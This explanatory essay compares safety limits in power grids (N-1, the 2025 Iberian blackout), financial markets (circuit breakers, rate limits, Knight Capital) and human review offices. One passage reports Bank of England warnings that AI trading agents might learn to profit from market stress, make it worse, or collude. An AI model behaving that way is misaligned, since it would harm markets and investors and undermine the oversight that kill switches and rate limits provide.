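Because the N-1 rule ignores how likely a failure is, the limit is the same in a thunderstorm as on a calm day. It is also the same whether a failure would black out a village or a capital. Suppose that keeping the three identical lines to 1,000 MW costs €10,000 an hour, because the city has to buy its other 500 MW from more expensive power stations nearby. Running the lines at 1,500 MW would avoid this cost, but any failure would cause a blackout costing €50 million. On a calm day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure each hour, the expected cost of blackouts is €500 an hour, so the N-1 limit wastes money. In a storm that raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is €50,000 an hour, so the limit is well worth the €10,000.

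GARPUR, a four-year European research project that began in 2013 and included seven grid operators, designed a replacement along these lines. According to its *Final Report Summary*, the operator minimises the combined cost of running the grid and of expected power cuts. Minimising cost alone might leave too high a chance of a very large blackout, so the operator must also meet a reliability target, such as a 99.9% probability of no severe interruption. The operator may ignore failures whose combined contribution to the risk is small enough, so the list of failures to plan for grows in a storm and shrinks in good weather. If no available action meets the target, the operator ignores more of the low-risk failures until one does.

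Four operators tested the method, and GARPUR called the results very promising. Heylen and colleagues also found that probabilistic rules lowered expected total costs, but their test networks had only five and 24 nodes. Most of the saving came from weighing the cost of precautions against the cost of acting after a failure. They warned that minimising cost without a reliability target can make the service considerably less reliable.

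*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2013) reports that engineers had proposed probabilistic rules since the 1970s, but no operator or regulator had accepted one by 2013. It lists the obstacles as poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who should pay, and the lack of a good way to measure the benefit to society. Nine European operators surveyed for *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards* (Haarla, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2014) gave similar reasons, and also thought the methods would be hard to understand and to justify to the public. N-1 had worked well enough, and anyone in a control room could apply it.

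The critics are right that N-1 costs more than it needs to on many days. But making a better decision requires failure rates for particular conditions, which are hard to get. In the example, the N-1 limit pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 1 in 5,000 an hour. If the lines have been through 1,000 hours of storms without a failure, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates above 3 in 1,000 an hour. The operator still can't tell whether the rate is above 1 in 5,000, but she can apply N-1 without knowing it.

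### The blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, puts the number of people affected at 55 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. A grid can therefore have dangerously high voltage while every line carries far less current than its limit.

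Starting at 12:03, power and voltage on the Spanish grid swung for nearly five minutes. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant. A slower oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. Following their procedure, the operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, reconnected lines and reduced exports to France. The swings died away, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

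ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence of events up to the loss of the cross-border lines. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the time of the blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
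| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | Blackout |

Each loss of generation raised the voltage further, which made more plants disconnect. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less as their output fell and none once disconnected. ENTSO-E's experts found that some conventional power stations also failed to control voltage as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

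The automatic defences made the problem worse. As frequency fell, they disconnected customers to rebalance generation and demand. This would help a grid that was only short of generation, but, as Bialek explains, it also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again.

Spain's operating limit also left little margin for error. Its 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Science Media Centre Spain, Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said the problem was voltage control and not renewable energy. Portugal's experience supports his view, because the country already required its renewable plants to help control voltage and, according to Bialek, had no voltage problems until the Spanish collapse brought down its grid.

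### Whether the grid met N-1 beforehand

Red Eléctrica (2026) says that, according to the final report, all the analyses showed the system meeting every security criterion. Those criteria would include N-1, but the company has an interest in the system being found compliant. In April 2026, Spain's markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and several power companies. ENTSO-E's briefing includes no finding on N-1 and describes the voltage after the oscillations as still within the operating range.

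Even if all the studies were favourable, the grid may not have been secure. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator met its legal obligations. This assumption was a boundary condition, like the seat belts behind the 1999 table of speeds, and it didn't hold on 28 April. A model that assumes power stations control voltage properly can pass every test on the list even when the real grid would fail one.

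If the 355 MW loss in Granada was enough to start the collapse by itself, the grid did not meet N-1, regardless of what the studies showed. The evidence doesn't settle whether it was enough, because voltage was already climbing and small generators, including rooftop solar panels, had been disconnecting during the previous minute, often for reasons that remain unknown. Red Eléctrica argues that this combination of events went far beyond what N-1 covers.

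Rouco (2026) disagrees in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, a study commissioned by Endesa and Iberdrola, power companies with an interest in the answer. He cites Spanish rules that require the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 MW of generation after a short circuit. The three disconnections totalled 1,635 MW by his count and 2,010 MW by ENTSO-E's, so the grid collapsed after a smaller loss than those rules specify.

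Rouco also calculated that, at the Carmona substation in the south, the grid could lose 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage rose uncontrollably. If the power stations that ran two days later had been running, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, the margin would have been 2,758 MW. By his figures, the grid could have survived any one of the three disconnections but not all of them together. The disconnections weren't independent, because rising voltage linked them. A list that treats each plant as a separate element misses this kind of common-cause failure.

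N-1 also relies on having time to recover between failures, but the second large disconnection came 19 seconds after the first. Red Eléctrica had asked for another gas-fired plant in Andalusia after the oscillations, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. EPRI, in a review that Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for, counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and noted that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks the contingency list.

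Past records would have helped in this case. On 22 and 24 April, the voltage at one substation in Extremadura had moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes, according to Rouco. EPRI found that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in Spain before. But counting only officially classified incidents might have hidden the problem. The European threshold for a voltage incident is more than 30 seconds above 110% of the normal level, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report. On the day of the blackout, Spain's voltage was above that level for only 16 seconds.

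The experts recommended that more generators actively control voltage, that operators check the settings at which plants disconnect, and that automatic defences respond to fast voltage changes. Spain has since begun authorising renewable plants to provide voltage control. These measures address how the grid's elements interact, which adding more single failures to the N-1 list would not do.

### When the data centres left

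On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Grid operators plan for this kind of failure, but they had not planned for the consequence it had. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault didn't, and the area had six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds.

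The grid could manage without the line, but about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected almost at once. NERC's investigators found that many of the centres had backup systems that counted disturbances. If a system counted three within a minute, it switched the centre to its own batteries and generators, and the centre stayed on them until someone reconnected it by hand. The backup systems protected the computers as intended, but so many centres used similar settings that the grid lost more demand than a large nuclear reactor could supply.

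Generation now exceeded the remaining demand, and frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to about 107% of normal. Operators disconnected equipment that was supporting the voltage, and nobody else lost power. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they mostly assumed customers would stay connected through a brief dip. As data centres grow, partly to serve AI, the same settings could disconnect a much larger load.

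NERC set up a task force on large loads that year. In September 2025, it issued an alert recommending that grid companies model how data centres respond to disturbances, study the effects of losing them, and set clear technical requirements before connecting new ones. The companies had to report their actions to NERC, but an alert at that level did not oblige them to adopt the recommendations. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, calculated that its grid could lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once before frequency rose too far. It based the figure on how the grid would respond, so it did not need a previous loss of that size to make the calculation.

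### Physical ratings and a chosen number of failures

A line's heat limit is much like the body's tolerance to impact. Engineers can measure it on a test line and apply the result wherever the same kind of wire is used in similar weather, including places with no history of failures. They still have to choose a safety margin, as Spain and Portugal did when they set different voltage limits for similar equipment.

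The "1" in N-1 is a convention that balances the cost of spare capacity against the harm from blackouts. No physical property of the grid makes one failure the right number to prepare for, and parts of Britain and Norway use a different number. The convention works best when failures are independent and operators have time between them. A company that depends on several AI suppliers would also have to choose how many failures to prepare for.

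A grid also changes faster than a human body. Bialek describes a shift from heavy rotating generators, whose response to a disturbance follows from physics, to solar plants and batteries, whose response depends on their software. A new control setting can therefore change what the grid will tolerate, even if every wire keeps its rating. The operator may not know about the setting until it causes many plants or data centres to respond at once.

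## Circuit breakers and rate limits in financial markets

A stock market can run short of buyers, much as a grid can run short of capacity. Buyers leave standing orders at an exchange, each for a set number of shares at a set price, and anyone who wants to sell immediately has to sell to them. Many of these orders come from market makers, firms that buy shares hoping to resell them at a slightly higher price. Their money is limited, so when prices fall sharply they tend to buy less or stop buying.

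Suppose buyers have placed orders for 10,000 shares at $100 and another 10,000 at each dollar below that. A program that sells 50,000 shares in one second fills the first five groups of orders and takes the price down to $96. If it sold the same shares over an hour, the price might hardly move, because investors who think $99 is cheap would have time to notice and send new orders. The risk of a sharp fall depends on how fast sell orders arrive compared with how fast new buyers do. Programs can send thousands of orders a second, while a fund manager may need several minutes to work out whether a fall reflects real news or a mistake.

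In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., until it was down about 9%, and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for one cent. The official investigation gave a large role to one fund's computer program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Chicago futures exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

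### How American exchanges stop trading

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a preset amount. The American market-wide version compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its close on the previous day. If the index closed at 5,000, the triggers are 4,650 (down 7%), 4,350 (down 13%) and 4,000 (down 20%). Each of the first two stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

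Computers check the index every second, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from banks, fund managers and trading firms. During a halt, investors can send and cancel orders on most exchanges. The exchange that lists each share then restarts trading in it with an auction that matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price. Since October 2020, the main index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, to give share traders an idea of where prices are heading.

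Individual stocks have their own limits, called price bands, under the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, so a stock averaging $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Most smaller companies have a 10% band. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in that stock for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

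The bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far it can fall in a day. A share losing 1% a minute would stay within 5% of its five-minute average, yet be down about 26% after half an hour. The market-wide halts limit the total fall from the previous day's close, regardless of speed.

### Rules written after crashes

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%. To limit their losses, many funds had been using programs that sold futures as prices fell, but each fund's selling pushed prices down for the others. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady found that trading had effectively stopped in parts of the market as buyers withdrew and systems failed. The task force preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

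| Year | Falls that halted trading | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19%) | The crash of October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | Years of rising prices, which had shrunk the old triggers |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | The halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20%, now on the S&P 500 | The Flash Crash of May 2010 |

The first triggers were set at fixed numbers of points, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could set them off. On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, only 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell another 200 points, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little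 evidence that buyers had been running out, and thought that setting the two triggers so close together might have added to the selling.

The exchanges then set the triggers much wider, and in May 2010 they proved too wide. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger switched off at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the plunge began. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC approved a trial of halts for single shares in June 2010, and price bands and the present market-wide triggers in May 2012. The working group describes the present levels of 7%, 13% and 20% as, in effect, a compromise between triggers that had been too low and triggers that had been too high.

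Each revision of the circuit breaker rules corrected the fault that the last accident had exposed, and then the next accident exposed another. A road authority works in a similar way when it treats sites where crashes have clustered.

### Limits on a single firm

A trading halt stops everyone, including traders who did nothing wrong, while other controls apply only to the firm or program causing trouble. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. These checks must block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition.

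An order limit caps how many orders a firm may send in a given time. A kill switch cancels a firm's unexecuted orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

| Control | Trigger | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., or 20% at any time | All shares and share options | Auctions after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall |
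| Price band | Best price stuck at the band's edge for 15 seconds | One share | Usually after five or ten minutes |
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a price, size or capital limit | That order | The broker corrects the order or reviews the limit |
| Order limit | Too many orders in a set time | Further orders from that sender | As soon as the sender is back within its limit |
| Kill switch | A person, or a preset loss or position | Every order from a firm or program | Someone finds the fault and reconnects |

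### The arithmetic of a rate limit

A rate limit makes it possible to calculate in advance how much damage a faulty program can do before anyone stops it. Many rate limits work like a bucket of tokens. The bucket holds *b* tokens when full, each action uses one, and new tokens arrive at a rate *r*. A program that has been quiet can take *b* actions at once, but after that it can act only as fast as new tokens arrive. If someone responds at time *t*, then

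actions before the response ≤ *b* + *r* × *t*.

Suppose a trading program has a burst allowance of 200 actions and a rate limit of 100 actions a minute, and its operators need 10 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The program can take at most 200 + 100 × 10 = 1,200 actions in that time. If a separate check prevents any action from losing more than $5,000, the firm can lose at most $6 million.

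A firm can also set the limit by working backwards from the loss it could survive, as a road engineer does from the force a body can take. If it can afford to lose $2 million, it can allow 400 actions. The burst uses 200, which leaves 200 to spread over 10 minutes, or 20 a minute. This calculation requires no record of past malfunctions, and the answer stays the same if the firm replaces the program with a faster one.

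This bound depends on three assumptions. If the staff take 45 minutes to respond, the program can take 200 + 20 × 45 = 1,100 actions at the lower rate and lose $5.5 million. The $5,000 cap on each loss must also hold, which is difficult when prices can jump. And if the limit applies to each account separately, someone running 50 accounts on the original settings could take 60,000 actions and lose $300 million. A firm therefore needs a limit that covers all its accounts together.

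### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Knight's router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the eighth server still held old router code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and that a setting in the new software accidentally switched it on. The old code had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code. So the server kept sending orders for shares that the customers already had.

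The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, at a rate of nearly 89,000 a minute. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault, but the emails had not been set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old code too.

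Under the limits in the example above, a program could have made only 4,700 trades in 45 minutes, losing roughly $540,000 at Knight's average loss of about $115 a trade. But 100 trades a minute would have been too few for Knight, whose router handled at least 1% of all American share trading. A limit high enough for a busy firm's ordinary business would still allow a large mistake.

A limit on the money at risk would have protected Knight better. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. Knight ended with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have ended the episode within seconds.

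Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that fault but did not check whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. A firm can base a cap on the loss it can afford without predicting which software will fail next.

### Four halts in March 2020

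Market-wide halts are harder to judge because they are rare. None occurred between 1997 and the pandemic, when the 7% trigger stopped US trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened.

The halts mostly worked mechanically. The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures trading stopped less smoothly because staff in Chicago had to halt it by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts were traded.

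It is less certain whether the halts calmed traders. The working group found that prices were less volatile after trading resumed and concluded that the halts appeared to have worked as intended, without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also reports favourable results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. But a halt begins when volatility is extreme, and extreme volatility usually subsides soon afterwards whether or not trading stops. This is the same regression to the mean that made blackspot treatment look so effective.

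*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* deals with this better by comparing changes around the halts with those in a comparison group. It found that prices became more volatile just after the market reopened, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. However, trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This supports the modest claim that halts give buyers time to arrive. The index fell further after all four halts, so they did not stop the decline.

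### The magnet effect

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on two of the first four trading days. On the second, 7 January, the trading day ended in less than half an hour, and the authorities withdrew the breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed prices in adjusting to news and contributed to volatility. The two triggers were even closer together than the American ones of 1997, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to do so quickly, before the market closed for the day.

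As prices approach the level at which trading will stop, the prospect of the halt speeds up the selling, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this can happen even when investors are calm and well informed. Investors can't sell during a halt if more bad news comes, so those who can't bear that risk sell beforehand. The price then has to drop far enough to persuade someone else to hold the shares through the halt, which brings it closer to the trigger. In the model, a market with a circuit breaker therefore has lower prices in general and becomes more volatile as it nears the trigger.

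They tested the model on futures trading from 2013 to 2020 by measuring how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. This let them use ordinary days as well as the few with halts. As the market neared a trigger, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicted. The main difficulty is that markets also become more volatile in a steep fall without a breaker, so part of the pattern may have other causes.

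*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) measured how strongly prices were drawn towards the daily upper price limits on individual shares. On one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker threshold, though this result comes from a small group of shares during a market collapse.

The American working group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found none. It noted that the index was down 6.07% on 11 March but turned back before reaching the 7% trigger. After each of the four halts, the market fell further but stopped short of the 13% trigger, by less than one percentage point on 16 March. This is weak evidence against the effect. A magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain, and trading was halted on four of the five days when the index fell at least 6%. Three of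 those halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for fear of a halt to build up. Only the slow decline of 18 March offered much of a test.

Together, the studies suggest that a magnet effect is likely when the trigger is tight and the halt is long, as in China, but it remains unproven for a 15-minute pause at 7%. Whether a breaker does more good than harm also depends on who is trading. In the working-paper version of the model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt could leave investors better or worse off. It hurts people who trade to pass on risks they can't bear, but it can protect people from their own irrational speculation.

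### Where the percentages came from

The 7% trigger is based on judgment and experience rather than a measurement of what a market can withstand. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen says regulators had little guidance and relied largely on "intuition and trial and error". The working group wrote that surgical precision wasn't possible and defended the present levels by citing more than 30 years of experience.

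In 1998 the SEC's staff said trading should halt only when prices fell so abruptly that the supply of ready buyers and sellers might run out. That is a tolerance limit, as in road design, and the fall in the index is a proxy for it, just as impact speed is a proxy for the force on a body. The index is a much worse proxy, though. In October 1997 it fell far enough to trigger a halt while buyers were still plentiful. In May 2010 buyers disappeared, but the fall was too small to trigger one. In the last few minutes before the halt on 18 March 2020, the number of shares offered and sought at the best prices was, for most kinds of shares, about the same as in an ordinary week in January. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working that month and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

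A given percentage fall is also more unusual in some markets than in others. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% fall should practically never happen. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, a fall of 5% or more should happen on about six trading days a year. Chen therefore recommends wider triggers in markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's. He also recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorder. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that a halt tied to volatility instead of the price level would weaken the magnet effect. The trigger would still not be a physical constant under these proposals, because the supply of buyers depends on what people and programs are willing to do, and it can disappear in seconds, as it did in 2010.

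Regulators are still choosing percentages by precedent. American exchanges are preparing to trade shares through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands for those hours in August. The bands should take effect on 6 December 2026, at 20% above and below the evening's reference prices. The exchanges copied the 20% from private trading venues that already operate overnight, and will propose a revised system once they have data. Trading won't pause automatically when a price hits the band, although the listing exchange may halt a share for the rest of the night. Borrowing the 20% is reasonable because the exchanges have no overnight history of their own, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measured limit.

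A broker's capital limit comes much closer to a real tolerance, because the broker can calculate the loss that would leave it unable to pay what it owes. These limits on individual firms are therefore the part of market safety that most resembles designing roads around human tolerance.

### AI trading agents and payments

These controls apply whether a person, an old program or an AI model sends the order, so they are useful even before AI trading has much of a track record. Regulators have begun to ask whether they are enough. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports similar concerns from Jonathan Hall, a committee member, who said that autonomous agents could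 also collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that investors still used AI largely for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). She worried that many trading agents might respond to the same event in the same way and so make prices swing further. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes agents herd. It is also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

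Herding is a common-cause failure that limits on individual firms don't contain. If 50 firms use the same model and each has the limits in the earlier example, they can take 60,000 actions in the same direction in 10 minutes without any firm exceeding its limits. A kill switch for the shared model would stop the selling but also remove any buying those firms had been doing. The grid in Virginia had a similar problem when data centres protected themselves all at once. A regulator would need to know how many firms depend on a model before deciding whether to switch it off.

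Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve everything an agent does. The rate limit is therefore more important, because it restricts what the agent can do before a person steps in.

She included agents that shop and pay for consumers in the same warning, but the reports of her speech mention no cap on their spending. Some existing rules come close to a cap. In the EU, a bank may skip the full identity check on an online payment of up to €30, but only until such payments since the last check total €100 or number five. Lawmakers wrote this rule with card fraud in mind, and other exemptions, such as the one for payees the customer has marked as trusted, could let an agent spend far more. Some companies are building spending limits into their own systems.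 A payment protocol that Google announced in September 2025 lets a customer sign an instruction in advance that includes a maximum price.

The arithmetic is the same for a household as for a trading firm. Suppose a shopping agent can spend up to £50 per purchase and can make three purchases at once, then one more each hour. If its owner sleeps for eight hours, she could wake up to 11 purchases totalling £550. If she can afford to lose at most £200, the agent can make only four purchases overnight, so after the first three it must wait until morning to make another. She can work out this limit without knowing how often shopping agents make mistakes.

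## How much work a human-staffed institution can review

Rate limits and trading halts restrict the people and programs that send orders. An office that receives applications, appeals or manuscripts from the public often can't restrict its senders in that way, and the resource it runs out of is the time of trained staff. Three quantities determine how much it can take on: the number of items people submit in a given period (*V*), the staff time each item needs for a proper review (*L*), and the staff time available (*C*). The office can review everything properly only while

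*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

An office with ten caseworkers who can each spend 30 hours a week on reviews has 300 review hours a week. If each application takes three hours, the office can review 100 a week. It would be 60 hours short if 120 applications arrived in a week, or if 100 arrived but each took 3.6 hours.

The formula comes from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can keep human review meaningful as AI makes submissions easy to produce. Naito points out that a patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work to review than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. An office that counts only applications would treat the two as equal work.

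Counting submissions can also exaggerate the workload. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's launch, but that most of the increase came from manuscripts that editors were much more likely to reject without sending to reviewers. Each of those rejections takes some of an editor's time but none of the reviewers'.

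### Why delays begin before the limit

An office gets into difficulty before its review load reaches *C*, because work arrives unevenly. On some mornings few cases come in and staff run out of work, but they can't save the idle hours for a morning when many arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, staff take cases in order, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. If an average of λ cases arrive each day and the office can decide μ, the mean time from arrival to decision is

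1 / (μ − λ) days.

For an office that can decide 100 cases a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 a day |

The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate times the average time each case stays open. At 110 arrivals a day, the office would have 2,500 open cases after 250 working days, and a new applicant would wait 25 days.

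Near the limit, a small increase in workload greatly lengthens the mean time. Raising arrivals from 95 to 99 a day, an increase of about 4%, makes the mean time five times as long. If arrivals stay at 95 but each case takes 5% more work, the office can decide only about 95.2 cases a day. The mean time then rises from 0.2 days to 4.2, but an official watching only the number of applications would see no change.

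The exact figures won't apply to real offices, which have many staff, deadlines and overtime. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue close to the limit can take months to build up. But delays climb steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with irregular arrivals, so an office needs spare hours just as a grid needs spare capacity on its lines.

### Delay and haste

If 120 applications a week arrive at the office with 300 hours of review time a week, the staff can still spend three hours on each and let the queue grow. That failure is easy to see because applicants complain and anyone can count the open cases. The staff can instead keep up by spending two and a half hours on each application, but then the queue looks healthy even though every review is shorter than it should be.

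The office's own error records may not reveal the problem either. Suppose 5% of 1,000 applications contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. The next year, applications double, reviewers have half as long for each, and they catch only 40% of the errors. They catch 40 again but miss 60, so the office records the same number of caught errors even though missed errors have risen sixfold. This is a serious weakness of designing from incident records, because they capture a smaller share of errors just as the number of errors grows.

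The United States Patent and Trademark Office has trouble with both delayed and rushed reviews. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) put its backlog at over 830,000 applications. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the American government's audit agency, counted 8,944 examiners at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, which works out to about 93 applications each. The nearly 50 examiners in GAO's focus groups said they put the number of applications they finish ahead of the quality of the review. GAO had found the same emphasis on output in 2016. The office has since required examiners to meet 100% of their production goals, up from 95%, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025).

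### What happens when patent examiners get less time

Patent examination provides unusually good evidence about rushed reviews, because the US patent office gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts that number by 10–15% with each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 of the government pay scale and 23.4 hours at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study how having less time affects reviews.

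The study followed about 9,000 patent examiners through 1.16 million applications and compared each examiner's work before and after promotion, so lasting differences in strictness between examiners could not explain the results. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

Frakes and Wasserman expected rushed examiners to grant more patents rather than make random mistakes. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. A common reason to refuse is that the invention would have been obvious to an expert, but showing this is slow because the examiner must piece together several earlier documents.

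| Measure | Average | Change from grade 7 to 14 | Change after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| American patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44% | not reported | −7.0 points |

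The last row covers about 172,000 American patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar but examination is more thorough. The results in that row suggest that the extra patents were weaker than usual. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those at grade 7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. Examiners at the highest grades can sign off their own decisions, which might lead them to grant more, but grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, which bring no such authority. Rates jumped after each promotion and then tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade, whereas they would have kept rising if examiners had gradually become lazier. Informal supervision may still have loosened with each promotion.

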